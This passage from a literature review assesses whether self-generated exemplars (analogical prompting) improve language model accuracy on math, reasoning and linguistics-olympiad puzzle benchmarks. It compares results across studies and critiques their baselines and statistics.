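Self-generated exemplars beat zero-shot chain of thought in all ten comparisons, by 1.8 to 10.9 points. Against few-shot prompting, they ranged from 1.0 points worse to 2.3 points better. With Llama 2 34B, a weaker open-weight model, they scored 3.6 to 11.1 points higher than zero-shot chain of thought and within 1.2 points of few-shot prompting. Li and colleagues therefore describe the method as comparable to few-shot prompting, a more modest conclusion than Yasunaga and colleagues drew.

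Li and colleagues' plain zero-shot scores make the method look much better, but they are a poor baseline. GPT-3.5-turbo scored 31.4% on GSM8K in their plain zero-shot condition and 75.0% in Yasunaga and colleagues'. Li and colleagues' prompt probably led the model to give only an answer, while Yasunaga and colleagues' let it write out its reasoning. A gain over 31.4% would therefore mostly measure the benefit of writing any reasoning at all.

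On HumanEval's programming problems, GPT-3.5-turbo scored 48.8% with a zero-shot prompt, 75.6% with its own exemplars and 73.8% with real exemplars. Li and colleagues also looked at the exemplars the model had written for 32 of the problems and found the same simple function among the first two in 17 cases. Exemplars that repeat across problems can't help by being closely analogous to each one. They may simply have shown the model what form the program should take.

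Li and colleagues ran one test on unfamiliar material, 200 additions of three-digit numbers in base five, which they expected to be rare in training data. GPT-3.5-turbo's own exemplars helped it a little, but less than human-written ones did. It scored 26.5% with a plain zero-shot prompt, 27.0% with its own exemplars and 28.0% with human-written ones. When it wrote out its reasoning, the scores were 19.0%, 24.0% and 27.0%, in the same order. Puzzles about little-known languages are also rare in training data, so this test is more relevant to rule induction than its small size suggests.

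### Strong and weak models, own and retrieved exemplars

A fixed set of exemplars is fairly easy to beat because it isn't tailored to the target problem. On GSM8K, Yasunaga and colleagues also compared self-generated exemplars with retrieved ones, using older OpenAI models from text-curie-001 to text-davinci-003. The strongest, text-davinci-003, scored 61% with its own exemplars and 57% with retrieved ones. Weaker models such as text-davinci-001 did better with retrieved exemplars.

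Yasunaga and colleagues explain the reversal by what each model learned in training. A strong model has learned from many related problems and can produce useful ones, while a weak model often writes invalid or unhelpful exemplars and gains more from solutions that have already been checked. This is plausible, but two things complicate the comparison. The text-davinci models' prompts included a demonstration of how to write exemplars. The retrieval program also matched problems by the similarity of their text, which can miss a problem with the same structure in different words, so a better search might have closed the four-point gap.

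Li and colleagues likewise found that self-generated exemplars did worse than human-written ones when the model wasn't strong enough. When asked for five exemplars, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 often wrote only one, or stopped following the required format after the first. Li and colleagues then used one exemplar for these models and five for GPT-3.5-turbo, which makes it hard to separate the effect of a model's strength from that of the number of exemplars.

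### Why it failed when it failed

To see where the method went wrong, Yasunaga and colleagues read the exemplars behind 50 mathematics problems that the model had solved and 50 that it had not:

| Exemplars | Solved problems | Failed problems |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant and correct | 33 | 28 |
| Relevant, but with wrong solutions | 10 | 12 |
| Irrelevant | 7 | 10 |

The two columns are surprisingly similar. In 28 of the 50 failures, the model had written relevant problems and solved them correctly, but still got the target problem wrong. Yasunaga and colleagues attribute 12 of these to a gap between the exemplars and the target problem, which was often harder. In eight, the model relied too heavily on a particular exemplar and was misled. The other eight had various causes, such as calculation errors. Checking the exemplars before using them would therefore not prevent these 28 failures. In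 17 of the 50 successes, the model reached the right answer even though its exemplars were irrelevant or wrong.

Li and colleagues found a much stronger link between correct exemplars and correct answers in a smaller sample from GSM8K. All five exemplars were correct for 13 of 20 solved problems, but for only two of 20 failed ones. Their standard was stricter, because a single wrong exemplar made the whole set count as incorrect, and some of the errors were superficial. For instance, Li and colleagues rounded the answers in the generated exemplars because GSM8K's answers are whole numbers, and this could turn a correct answer into a wrong one. They also found that most of the flawed exemplars for solved problems had sound reasoning.

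Neither count shows that bad exemplars cause failures. A hard target problem tends to lead to hard exemplars, so wrong exemplars and wrong answers would occur together even if the exemplars had no effect. Testing whether the exemplars have an effect requires changing them while keeping the target problem the same.

### What the successful tasks have in common

In all of these tasks, the solver either already knows the rules or finds them in the question. A grade-school word problem requires ordinary arithmetic, and the probability problem about the two pilots requires a standard textbook method. A programming problem describes in words what the program must do. It usually includes sample inputs and outputs, but these only illustrate the description, unlike the translated sentences in the Rapa Nui puzzle.

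The BIG-Bench tasks are no closer to rule induction. *BIG-Bench Extra Hard* (Kazemi, Fatemi and colleagues, 2025) replaces each of the 23 tasks in BIG-Bench Hard with a more difficult one. It describes the original logical deduction task as needing only a few simple steps of deduction, and the original word sorting task as simple sorting. Its list of the broad skills behind the old tasks has 11 entries, including deduction, counting and arithmetic, but not induction. Kazemi and colleagues added induction as a new skill, and one of the tasks they included for it was Linguini, a set of linguistics olympiad puzzles.

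This limits what we can predict from the early successes about rule induction. Rule-induction puzzles usually have different rules, so a correct exemplar may show the model how to search for a rule without containing the one it needs. None of the early tests measured whether such an exemplar is enough to solve the puzzle.

The models in these experiments have also long been superseded. OpenAI withdrew text-curie-001 and the text-davinci models in January 2024, and its *Deprecations* page set October 23, 2026 as the shutdown date for GPT-3.5-turbo and the original GPT-4. GPT-3.5-turbo scored 37.3% on MATH with analogical prompting, while the best model in Vals AI's *MATH 500* (2026), which uses 500 of the same problems, scored 96.4%. Vals AI has stopped running the test on new models because scores are so close to the maximum. Leading models had already passed 90% on BIG-Bench Hard by early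 2025, according to Kazemi and colleagues.

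## Do newer models still gain from it?

Newer models mostly don't gain from writing their own worked examples, at least on the multiple-choice and mathematics questions researchers have tested. These models usually write out their reasoning unprompted, and developers have trained some, called reasoning models, to reason at length before answering. In the best-controlled comparison so far, asking models to write their own examples worked about as well as telling them to think step by step, and it gave no measurable benefit to models that were already reasoning.

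### Eight prompts under one procedure

Studies of prompting techniques are hard to compare because each tends to use its own models, wording and scoring. Preet, Lin and Patel (2026), in *ReasonLab*, tested eight techniques with the same procedure on ten sets of multiple-choice questions, covering subjects such as medicine, physics, mathematics and industrial sensors. One was the one-pass version of analogical prompting with three exemplars. The baseline was a direct prompt that asked only for the letter of the answer.

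Preet and colleagues ran the direct prompt on many more models than the other techniques, including the strongest ones. It averaged 60.79% overall but only 48.27% on the weaker models that also received the other prompts, so raw averages would have made it look better relative to the other techniques. They therefore compared the techniques only on combinations of model and dataset where all eight had run.

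The comparison has two groups of models. The first has eight from the Llama, Mistral and Granite families, with no reasoning requested beyond what the prompt asks for. The second has four open-weight reasoning models, two from OpenAI's GPT-OSS family and two from Alibaba's Qwen3 family.

| Prompt | No reasoning requested | Reasoning enabled |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 48.27% | 70.84% |
| Self-generated exemplars | 52.96% | 70.46% |
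| Plan, then solve | 52.88% | 70.32% |
| Step by step | 52.68% | 70.69% |
| Step by step, as an engineer | 52.52% | 70.33% |
| Step by step, with "inductive reasoning" | 52.19% | 70.67% |
| Background document first | 47.17% | 67.89% |
| Direct prompt repeated | 47.12% | 70.45% |

In the first group, self-generated exemplars had the highest score, 4.69 points above the direct prompt, and they beat it in 64 of the 80 combinations. But the step-by-step instruction gained 4.41 points with a single sentence. The 0.28-point difference is not statistically significant, and neither are the differences among the other techniques that ask for reasoning. The analogical prompt also tells the model to explain its solution to the target problem, and this request for a chain of thought could account for nearly all of the gain.

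With GPT-3.5-turbo, Yasunaga and colleagues found gains of 2.0 to 12.8 points over the step-by-step instruction on mathematics and logic tasks. The prompt wording in the newer test may explain part of the decline. Preet and colleagues used a template written for questions about industrial sensors, with a suggestion that the exemplars involve "different failure modes", and kept this wording even for medicine and mathematics. They therefore treat the score as a lower bound on what a better-adapted prompt would achieve.

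In the second group, self-generated exemplars scored 70.46%, slightly below the direct prompt's 70.84%. The direct prompt did better in 23 of the 40 combinations and the exemplars in 16, with one tie. The reported *p*-value of 0.466 implies a 95% confidence interval from a loss of about 1.4 points to a gain of about 0.7. The interval allows for a small average benefit, but not one as large as the 4.69 points in the first group.

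Only one technique had a clear effect on the reasoning models, and it lowered accuracy by 2.95 points. Preet and colleagues call it "Self-Generate", but the model writes a background document instead of exemplars and then answers from that document. They suggest that accuracy falls because the document can be wrong and the model then relies on it. Pasting generated exemplars into a second prompt carries a similar risk.

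### The effect of turning reasoning on

Some commercial models let the user turn reasoning on or off, so researchers can measure its effect within a single model. Turning it on raised GPT-5.4's accuracy by 12.74 points, from 61.20% to 73.94%, but raised Claude Sonnet 4's by only 2.10 points, from 68.11% to 70.22%. With reasoning on, raising the limit from 1,024 to 8,192 reasoning tokens added between 0.48 and 2.10 points across four model families. On average, the models used no more than a fifth of the 8,192 tokens.

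The 12.74 points are not directly comparable with the 4.69 points from self-generated exemplars because they come from a different model. The direct prompt also asked GPT-5.4 for only a letter, so a step-by-step instruction might have produced some of the gain without the reasoning setting. Preet and colleagues did not test this. They ran the full set of prompts only on the 12 models in the table because they could not hold the settings of commercial reasoning models constant. They did not give the analogical prompt to any GPT-5, Claude or Gemini model.

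Gwak, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Not the Example, but the Process*, tested analogical prompting on some commercial models, but not on reasoning models. When their prompts withheld the chain of thought, having GPT-4.1 write one exemplar first raised its accuracy from 48.8% to 57.9% on GSM8K and from 33.3% to 39.4% on MATH. GPT-4.1 was performing far below its ability in these tests, since GPT-3.5-turbo had scored 75.0% on GSM8K three years earlier when it was free to write out its working.

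The gain nearly disappeared with a chain of thought. On MATH, GPT-4o-mini went from 75.36% to 76.59% and Gemini 1.5 Flash from 78.23% to 79.06%. Differences that small could be due to chance even on 5,000 problems.

### Would better exemplars help?

Self-generated exemplars might fail to help because they aren't good enough. In *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, Cheng, Pan and colleagues (2025) tested exemplars from other sources on GSM8K and MATH. They used open-weight models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, mainly from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families. Every prompt, with or without exemplars, included an instruction to reason step by step, so the comparison measured what the exemplars added beyond that instruction.

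Cheng, Pan and colleagues first used solved problems from the training sets as exemplars, choosing them at random or by methods that favour, for instance, varied problems or long solutions. After they corrected a scoring program that had marked many right zero-shot answers as wrong, eight exemplars gave the stronger models about the same accuracy as zero-shot chain of thought, or lower. Fewer exemplars occasionally beat zero-shot by about 0.2 points on GSM8K, but on MATH nearly every selection did worse than zero-shot.

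They then replaced the solutions with ones written by two more capable models, Qwen2.5-Max and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. These exemplars generally worked better than the ordinary ones. In a few settings they beat zero-shot prompting, such as when Qwen2.5-72B was given six solutions by Qwen2.5-Max before each MATH problem. But the advantage was not consistent, and the longer prompts cost more.

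Exemplars did clearly help weaker models, such as Llama 3.2 with 1 billion parameters and two older models with about 7 billion, Llama 2 and the original Qwen. But Qwen2.5 did best without any, even at 1.5 billion parameters. Cheng, Pan and colleagues suspect that recent models were trained on so many worked solutions that a few more in the prompt add nothing.

Weak models need exemplars most, but Yasunaga and colleagues found that these models often write bad ones under analogical prompting. Models strong enough to write good exemplars may no longer need them.

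### Do strong models ignore exemplars?

Cheng, Pan and colleagues tested whether the content of the exemplars mattered by replacing half of the words in the worked solutions with "XXX", replacing all of them, or shuffling them into nonsense. In most settings, this hardly lowered the accuracy of Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 72 billion parameters. With half the words replaced, the largest model sometimes did slightly better than with the intact text.

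They also looked at attention weights, which determine how much a model draws on each earlier token when it produces the next one. In Qwen2.5-7B, the weights were lower on the exemplars than on the instructions and the target problem. They conclude that strong models largely ignore the exemplars.

The damage experiment is weaker evidence for this than it first appears, because if intact exemplars don't raise accuracy, there is little benefit to lose when they turn into nonsense. The experiment does show that a page of nonsense did little harm.

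Another of their results suggests that exemplars affect individual answers even when average accuracy stays the same. Llama-3.1-8B got 183 GSM8K questions wrong without exemplars and 182 wrong with eight of them, but only 91 questions were in both sets. Adding exemplars therefore corrected 92 answers and made 91 others wrong, changing the outcome on about 14% of the 1,319 questions. Many of these changes may have nothing to do with the content of the exemplars, since almost any change to a prompt can change a borderline answer.

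### Exemplars in the model's own style

Pushkin, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve*, came closer to testing self-generated exemplars. They took problems from GSM8K's training set and had each model solve them itself, then kept only the solutions with correct answers. These are the results with eight randomly chosen exemplars, alongside the two zero-shot baselines:

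| Model | Zero-shot | Zero-shot, step by step | Dataset's solutions | Model's own solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathstral-7B | 83.8% | 86.1% | 73.0% | 85.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 88.6% | 90.9% | 86.4% | 91.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 67.3% | 81.4% | 79.8% | 82.0% |

Compared with the step-by-step instruction, the models' own solutions lowered Mathstral's accuracy by 0.6 points and raised that of the other two models by the same amount. Mathstral, which its developer trained specifically for mathematics, never gained from them, whether it was given one exemplar or sixteen. Llama-3.1-8B, the weakest of the three, gained 3.0 points with sixteen exemplars, reaching 84.4%.

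The dataset's solutions did much worse, especially for Mathstral. Pushkin and colleagues attribute this to having to imitate someone else's style and format, which distracts a model from the problem. Self-generated exemplars can therefore beat few-shot prompting without improving on zero-shot prompting. Mathstral's own solutions beat the dataset's by 12.5 points, which would look like strong evidence for self-generation if the table had no zero-shot columns.

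Pushkin and colleagues used the reference answers to discard wrong solutions, which favored self-generation because analogical prompting has no such filter. However, their exemplars weren't tailored to the target problem. The paper is recent, but its models date from 2024, and none is a reasoning model in the current sense.

### When exemplars make reasoning models worse

In *From Harm to Help*, Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025) gave reasoning models exemplars that should have been excellent. For each target problem, they retrieved the most similar problems from a collection of 114,000, along with long solutions written by DeepSeek-R1. The models were either from the Qwen3 family or smaller models trained on DeepSeek-R1's output, and for the latter the exemplars even matched the style of their training data.

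Accuracy fell for every model Wang and colleagues tried. On the 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), one exemplar lowered accuracy by roughly 6 to 16 points and three lowered it by up to 35. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the losses were 1 to 5 points with one exemplar and 4 to 8 with three. AIME has only 30 problems a year, so its figures are rough, but the losses on both tests grew with more exemplars.

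They propose two causes. One is that a model treats a similar problem as the same problem and copies steps from it, which resembles the "misleading by similarity" that Zhang and colleagues had seen in a much older model. Their example of this copying is not convincing, because the step they count as an error is correct. The target problem concerns arrangements of the digits 1 to 8 that are divisible by 22, and the model made the digits in odd positions and those in even positions each add up to 18. The digits total 36, and divisibility by 11 requires the two sums to be equal or to differ by a multiple of 11. Since the total is even, the difference must also be even, so the smallest possible difference other than zero is 22. Four different digits would then have to add up to 7, but the four smallest add up to 10.

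The other proposed cause is that the model fails to carry over the useful part of the exemplar's strategy. In one target problem, nobody in a row of chairs may sit between two occupied chairs, which rules out three occupied chairs in a row. The exemplar was a problem about adjacent pairs, solved by listing every forbidden pair. The model could have listed the forbidden triples the same way, but it assumed that no two people could sit next to each other, which is a stricter rule.

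If this diagnosis is right, exemplars might help when a model first extracts their general lesson and then solves the target problem without seeing the exemplars. Wang and colleagues built such a procedure, and it raised GPT-4.1's accuracy on AIME from 34.0% to 48.0%. OpenAI's reasoning model o1-mini gained only 2.7 points, less than one problem. Like the tutorial that Yasunaga and colleagues added for programming, the procedure gives the model a general method as well as particular cases.

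*Innate Reasoning is Not Enough* (2025), by contrast, reports that exemplars greatly improved the scores of reasoning models from the DeepSeek-R1 family on the 2024 AIME, and that a single exemplar usually worked best. The 32-billion-parameter model scored 467% higher than it did with a direct prompt. A score can rise that much only if it starts below 18%, so the direct prompt may have kept the model from reasoning as it normally would. As Wang and colleagues also found, adding more exemplars after the first often lowered accuracy.

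### What developers recommend

Developers' advice has moved in the same direction. OpenAI's guidance for reasoning models, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, is to try a prompt without examples first and add a few only if the task has more complex requirements. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that OpenAI also told users of its early reasoning models to avoid the phrase "think step by step", since these models do so anyway. OpenAI's advice for the newer GPT-5.5 is to describe the desired result and leave out step-by-step guidance unless the exact path matters. Analogical prompting is step-by-step guidance, since it tells the model to write three problems and solve them before turning to the real one.

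OpenAI's *Prompt engineering* guide still presents exemplars as a way to steer a model towards a new task. Its example uses product reviews labelled positive, negative or neutral, which show the model which labels the user wants and how to present them. Self-generated exemplars can't supply this information, because the model that writes them has no information about the user's wishes beyond what is in the prompt.

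The company that gives this advice can test its models extensively, but the advice doesn't include test results. It also concerns general use and doesn't mention analogical prompting.

### How far this applies to rule induction

Most questions in these experiments require knowledge or methods that a model could have learned in training. Cheng, Pan and colleagues' explanation, that strong models have already learned from many worked solutions, is less persuasive for a puzzle in a language the model has hardly seen. An exemplar from a related language might hint at the puzzle's rule, but a reasoning model may use the same knowledge without being told to write one.

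The closest test on stronger models uses a different kind of analogy. *ARCANA* (Chen, Wang and Wang, 2026) introduces 200 coloured-grid puzzles whose hidden rules resemble something in the real world. In one, teal cells stand for ice and melt only where they touch red cells, which stand for hot water. Each puzzle comes with three to five input-output pairs. One set of prompts presented the grids as numbers and asked for the answer, in some versions after explicit reasoning. The other set also included pictures of the grids and told the model to name an object or phenomenon that the rule resembled.

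| Model | Without the analogy and pictures | With them |
|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.2 | 38.28% | 37.32% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 23.92% | 18.66% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 14.35% | 11.00% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.22% | 5.74% |

These are exact-match scores, and all four fell. When Chen, Wang and Wang allowed small errors, such as a single wrong cell, GPT 5.2's score instead rose from 40.19% to 42.11%. They also found that correct analogies tended to accompany correct answers. On puzzles about pulleys, Gemini 3 Pro always produced a suitable analogy and got 67% of the answers right, while GPT 5.2 never produced one and got every answer wrong. This doesn't show that the analogies helped, because a model that has already worked out the rule can also produce an analogy for it.

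Naming a phenomenon requires much less of a model than writing and solving a similar puzzle, so these scores are weak evidence about self-generated exemplars. The pictures also make the scores harder to interpret, because Chen, Wang and Wang cite earlier work in which adding images made models less accurate, and they did not run the analogy prompt without pictures.

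## Does it raise accuracy on linguistic puzzles?

In the main experiment on rule induction, the two-stage version of analogical prompting raised accuracy for the two strongest models, while the one-pass version lowered it for every model tested with it. Using its own exemplars in two stages, GPT-4o answered 21 more of the 272 questions correctly than with its best ordinary prompt, and Llama-3.1-405B answered five more. Llama's gain could easily be chance. GPT-4o's is probably more than chance, but Ramji and Ramji changed several things at once, so the exemplars may not account for all of it.

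### The two sets of puzzles

Most of the tests used modeLing, the set that includes the Rapa Nui puzzle. It has 48 puzzles, each with several questions about the same data. Ramji and Ramji list question counts for its 19 languages that add up to 272. The counts range from 37 for Rapa Nui and 36 for Bangime down to four for Abun. According to *UNVEILING* (Choudhary, Srivatsa and colleagues, 2025), about 80% of the set deals with word order, including the order of nouns and adjectives, and the rest deals with possession and meaning.

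The second set, LINGOLY, comes from the UK Linguistics Olympiad, a competition for school students. It has 90 puzzles with 1,133 questions, and two-thirds of the questions come from its two hardest levels. All of modeLing's puzzles are of one type, known as Rosetta Stone, but LINGOLY has six. The definitions below follow the competition's own, as quoted by Majmudar, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *From Rosetta to Match-Up*:

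| Type | What the solver receives | What the solver does |
|---|---|---|
| Rosetta Stone | Phrases with their translations | Translates new phrases |
| Match-Up | Phrases and translations, mostly unpaired | Pairs them |
| Pattern | Related forms of words | Continues the pattern or finds the exceptions |
| Monolingual | Text in an unknown language, with almost no translation | Translates from it |
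| Computational | A description of a logical system | Analyses and applies the system |
| Text | Whole passages in different languages or scripts | Works out the rules from context |

The models scored near zero on modeLing without the given data, which Ramji and Ramji take as evidence that the answers had not leaked into the models' training. But when Choudhary and colleagues ran a similar check, they dropped seven of modeLing's 48 puzzles because GPT-4o had answered questions from them without the data. They dropped 22 of LINGOLY's 45 Rosetta Stone puzzles for the same reason. LINGOLY's puzzles are on the competition's website, and some of its languages, such as Nepali, are fairly well documented.

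### What the models scored without analogies

Three baselines supply the given data. One adds nothing else, one adds an instruction to work step by step, and one adds both that instruction and the solved Spanish puzzle about red apples. These are their exact-match scores on modeLing, with the one-pass version of analogical prompting in the last column:

| Model | Data only | Step by step | Step by step, Spanish exemplar | Analogical, one pass |
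|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 25.74% | 26.10% | 38.60% | 2.21% |
| GPT-4 | 56.25% | 45.22% | 45.59% | 34.93% |
| GPT-4o | 59.19% | 58.82% | 55.88% | 38.60% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 22.79% | 16.91% | 23.16% | 3.31% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 45.22% | 44.49% | 42.28% | 27.21% |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 61.76% | 59.19% | 65.81% | 22.43% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 22.43% | 22.06% | 16.18% | 1.10% |
| Mixtral-8x22B | 45.59% | 43.38% | 39.71% | 34.56% |
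| Aya-23-8B | 9.93% | 7.35% | 5.88% | not tested |
| Aya-23-35B | 23.53% | 20.59% | 14.34% | not tested |

The step-by-step instruction lowered the score of every model except GPT-3.5-turbo. Ramji and Ramji point out that the stronger models were already reasoning without it, and that telling them to reason again led to answers that were off by a few characters, such as a wrong verb ending. The Mixtral models had a different problem. In one puzzle, Mixtral-8x22B worked out and listed seven words, couldn't find an eighth, and declined to translate the phrase. GPT-4o tended to offer several candidate answers when it was similarly stuck. Exact match gives no credit for a refusal, so part of the gap between these models reflects how often they guess.

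With the Spanish exemplar, Llama-3.1-405B answered 18 more questions correctly than with the step-by-step instruction alone, and GPT-3.5-turbo answered 34 more, but GPT-4o answered eight fewer.

For this baseline, Ramji and Ramji tried two limits on the length of the answer, 512 tokens and 4,096, and kept the better score for each model. Llama-3.1-405B scored 37.87% with the short limit and 65.81% with the long one. It needed the longer limit because it explained every word in the data before translating anything. The difference is 76 questions, more than three times GPT-4o's gain from analogical prompting. The long limit hurt Llama-3.1-70B, which fell from 42.28% to 1.1% because it repeated the same reasoning step until it ran out of tokens.

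The length limit may also partly explain why the one-pass version failed. All eight models scored lower with it than with any of the three baselines that included the data. Ramji and Ramji blame the prompt for asking the model to do too much at once. But Llama-3.1-405B, the stronger model, oddly scored below Llama-3.1-70B here, and the same reversal appeared in the Spanish baseline under the 512-token limit. If the one-pass runs had a similar limit, some models may have used it up on the six puzzles and never reached an answer.

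### Who wrote the exemplars and who solved the puzzle

For the two-stage version, Ramji and Ramji tried GPT-4o, Llama-3.1-405B and the multilingual Aya-23-35B in every pairing of generator and solver. The table gives each score with the number of questions it represents, and the first row shows each solver's best baseline:

| Exemplars written by | GPT-4o as solver | Llama-3.1-405B as solver | Aya-23-35B as solver |
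|---|---|---|---|
| No model (best baseline) | 59.19% (161) | 65.81% (179) | 23.53% (64) |
| GPT-4o | 66.91% (182) | 71.69% (195) | 21.32% (58) |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 67.28% (183) | 67.65% (184) | 20.22% (55) |
| Aya-23-35B | 65.44% (178) | 71.32% (194) | 15.44% (42) |

The gains given in the paper's abstract, 8.1 points for GPT-4o and 5.9 for Llama-3.1-405B, come from the best pairing for each solver, in which the other model wrote the exemplars. When each model used its own exemplars, GPT-4o gained 7.7 points and Llama-3.1-405B gained 1.8.

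Llama's small gain depends heavily on the choice of baseline. In the two-stage version, the prompt tells the solver to work step by step, so the closest baseline has the same instruction and no exemplars. With that baseline, GPT-4o got 160 questions right and Llama 161. Their own exemplars added 22 and 23, so the two models gained about equally. Llama also gained from the Spanish puzzle, a single worked example written by people, which gave it most of the improvement it got from its own exemplars. GPT-4o did worse with the Spanish puzzle, so its best baseline had no exemplar.

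Aya-23-35B never benefited as a solver. It answered six fewer questions correctly with GPT-4o's exemplars, nine fewer with Llama's and 22 fewer with its own. Ramji and Ramji tested Llama-3.1-8B in the same way, and it scored between 19.12% and 22.30%, also below its best baseline of 23.16%. Exemplars from a stronger model didn't raise either model above its baseline, so bad exemplars can't be their only difficulty. The exemplars also make the prompt longer, and a weak model has to keep several unfamiliar languages apart.

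The same weak models were surprisingly good at generating exemplars. Llama-3.1-405B answered ten more questions correctly with Aya's exemplars than with its own. It scored 70.96% with exemplars from Llama-3.1-8B, which solves fewer than a quarter of the puzzles itself. Ramji and Ramji suggest that Aya's training in many languages makes it a good source of analogies, which a strong solver can use. That doesn't explain why exemplars from Llama-3.1-8B, which has no such specialisation, worked almost as well.

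A simpler reading is that the choice of generator hardly matters. All four generators raised both strong solvers above their best baselines, and for each solver the best and worst generators were only about 11 questions apart. Llama-3.1-405B named the right language family much more often than GPT-4o did, yet its exemplars helped GPT-4o answer only one extra question correctly and were the least useful of the four to Llama itself. If exemplar quality drove the gain, the generators should have differed more. Most of the benefit comes either from features that even poor exemplars share or from something else in the two-stage prompts, such as the name of the target language.

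### How much could be chance?

A score on 272 questions is an estimate of how the model would do on all puzzles of the same kind. If a model's true accuracy is *p* and it answers *n* unrelated questions, the standard error of its score is

SE = √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

The standard error is √(0.669 × 0.331 / 272), or 2.9 percentage points, for GPT-4o's score of 66.91%, and 3.0 points for its baseline of 59.19%. A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors either way, so it runs from roughly 61% to 73% for the 66.91% score and from 53% to 65% for the baseline.

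If the two prompts had been tested on different questions, the standard error of the difference would be √(2.9² + 3.0²), or about 4.1 points. GPT-4o's gain of 7.7 points is 1.9 times that, just short of the usual threshold for significance, while Llama's gain of 1.8 points is less than half of its standard error. Because both prompts were tested on the same questions, a paired test would probably give stronger evidence for GPT-4o's gain, but it requires the answers to each question.

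The formula also understates the standard error because the questions within a puzzle are related. As Majmudar and colleagues note, contestants can't solve them in isolation, since they have to work out the rules from all the examples together. A solver who gets the word order wrong tends to miss several questions. All ten models that Choudhary and colleagues tested solved an Engenni puzzle completely, while none solved more than one question of a puzzle in Ayutla Mixe, a Mexican language with complicated verb forms. If every puzzle were all or nothing in this way, modeLing would in effect contain 48 observations, and the standard error of GPT-4o's score would be 6.8 points. The true standard error is between 2.9 and 6.8 points.

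Ramji and Ramji report running the test three times, but the sample is still 272 questions rather than 816, because repeated answers to the same question are strongly related. *evalci* (2026), a paper on statistical software for model evaluations, cites earlier work in which allowing for such repeats more than tripled the standard error. Repeated runs do show how much a score varies when the same model is given the same prompt again. The first version of Ramji and Ramji's paper gave only averages, and the published version adds a standard deviation to each. For the pairings in the table, these range from 0.30 to 1.31 points, which would make GPT-4o's gain much larger than the variation between runs.

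However, every average score in the two main tables of results corresponds to a whole number of questions out of 272, even though the mean of three whole numbers is a whole number only about a third of the time. The runs reportedly differed for 38 of the 41 scores above zero, so the chance of this happening with ordinary averages is negligible. The standard deviations follow the same pattern. Three runs with 182, 183 and 184 correct answers would produce a standard deviation of 0.30 points, while runs with 182, 182 and 183 would produce 0.17, a value that never appears.

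Other scores in the paper look like averages of three runs. For example, Llama-3.1-8B's score with GPT-4o's exemplars equals 60⅔ correct answers. The main scores might come from single runs, or someone might have rounded them at an intermediate step, though rounding only the averages wouldn't explain the standard deviations. The counts from each run would settle this. Without them, the reported standard deviations are weak evidence that the results are stable. Even if they are correct, they don't measure the larger uncertainty about how the method would do on other puzzles.

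### Languages without relatives

GPT-4o's score on Bangime rose from 27.8% (10 of 36 questions) to 50% (18 of 36), a much larger improvement than on the set as a whole. Bangime should have been a hard case, because the method uses grammar from related languages and Bangime has no known relatives.

Ramji and Ramji count 46 questions, mostly about Bangime, Mapudungun and Seri, for which GPT-4o wrote exemplars in made-up languages. Its accuracy on these questions rose from 31.88% to 52.90%, or nearly ten more correct answers. On the remaining 226 questions, it gained a little over 11 correct answers, or five percentage points. Almost half of GPT-4o's improvement therefore came from the sixth of the questions where the exemplars contained no information about any real related language.

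Ramji and Ramji suggest that writing puzzles in another language, real or invented, works as a warm-up for reasoning about grammar. They also report that in baselines without the instruction to think about language families, models often treated the target language as imaginary. The first stage of the method made them treat it as a real language with no relatives, and that change might itself have helped, regardless of the exemplars' content. Choudhary and colleagues describe a Bangime puzzle on which most models, using ordinary prompts, solved every question but one. Models can therefore solve at least some of the Bangime material without analogies, so it is unclear why GPT-4o's initial score was so low.

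In another experiment, GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-405B both did better when they inferred the language family themselves than when the prompt supplied it. Ramji and Ramji had expected supplying the family to show the most the method could achieve, since the generator could no longer choose the wrong one. They suggest that a model given the family's name listed many of its languages and tried to write puzzles in all of them, and that the extra exemplars acted as noise.

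The comparison changed the number of exemplars as well as the accuracy of the family label, so it can't show that knowing the true family is useless. The labels also varied in quality. For Dogon and Engenni, the label was "Niger-Congo", a family of well over a thousand languages, most of which would be poor guides to either. For Bangime and Kutenai, the label was "Language Isolate", so the completed prompt asked for other languages in the "Language Isolate family", which doesn't exist because an isolate is a language without relatives. Bangime and Kutenai account for 41 of the 272 questions.

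### The larger gains on LINGOLY

On LINGOLY, Ramji and Ramji tested only GPT-4o with its own exemplars. Each table cell shows GPT-4o's baseline score to the left of the arrow and its score with two-stage analogical prompting to the right. The levels run from easiest to hardest, and a dash means LINGOLY has no such puzzles.

| Level | Rosetta Stone | Pattern | Match-Up | Monolingual | Computational | Text |
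|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakthrough | 79% → 86% | 47% → 80% | – | – | – | 100% → 100% |
| Foundation | 62% → 80% | 67% → 69% | 100% → 100% | – | 0% → 0% | – |
| Intermediate | 34% → 64% | 58% → 83% | – | – | – | – |
| Advanced | 26% → 51% | 53% → 73% | 33% → 50% | 0% → 19% | – | – |
| Round 2 | 12% → 41% | 27% → 49% | 30% → 42% | 0% → 14% | – | – |

Accuracy rose in 14 of the 17 cells and fell in none. Two of the three unchanged cells were already at 100%. The third was for computational puzzles, and GPT-4o got none of them right either way. These puzzles describe a system and ask the solver to apply it, so exemplars from a related language would help little. On Rosetta Stone puzzles, accuracy rose by 7 points at the easiest level and by 25 to 30 points at the three hardest, where the baseline left far more room to improve.

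These gains are less impressive because Ramji and Ramji took the baseline from scores that LINGOLY's creators had published instead of running it themselves. Both teams used the same version of GPT-4o, but with different prompts. The scoring may also have differed, because Ramji and Ramji handled misformatted responses by hand, as they had on modeLing. If LINGOLY's creators scored responses more strictly, GPT-4o would have lost points in the baseline for formatting alone. This could also explain the baseline of exactly 0% on the monolingual puzzles.

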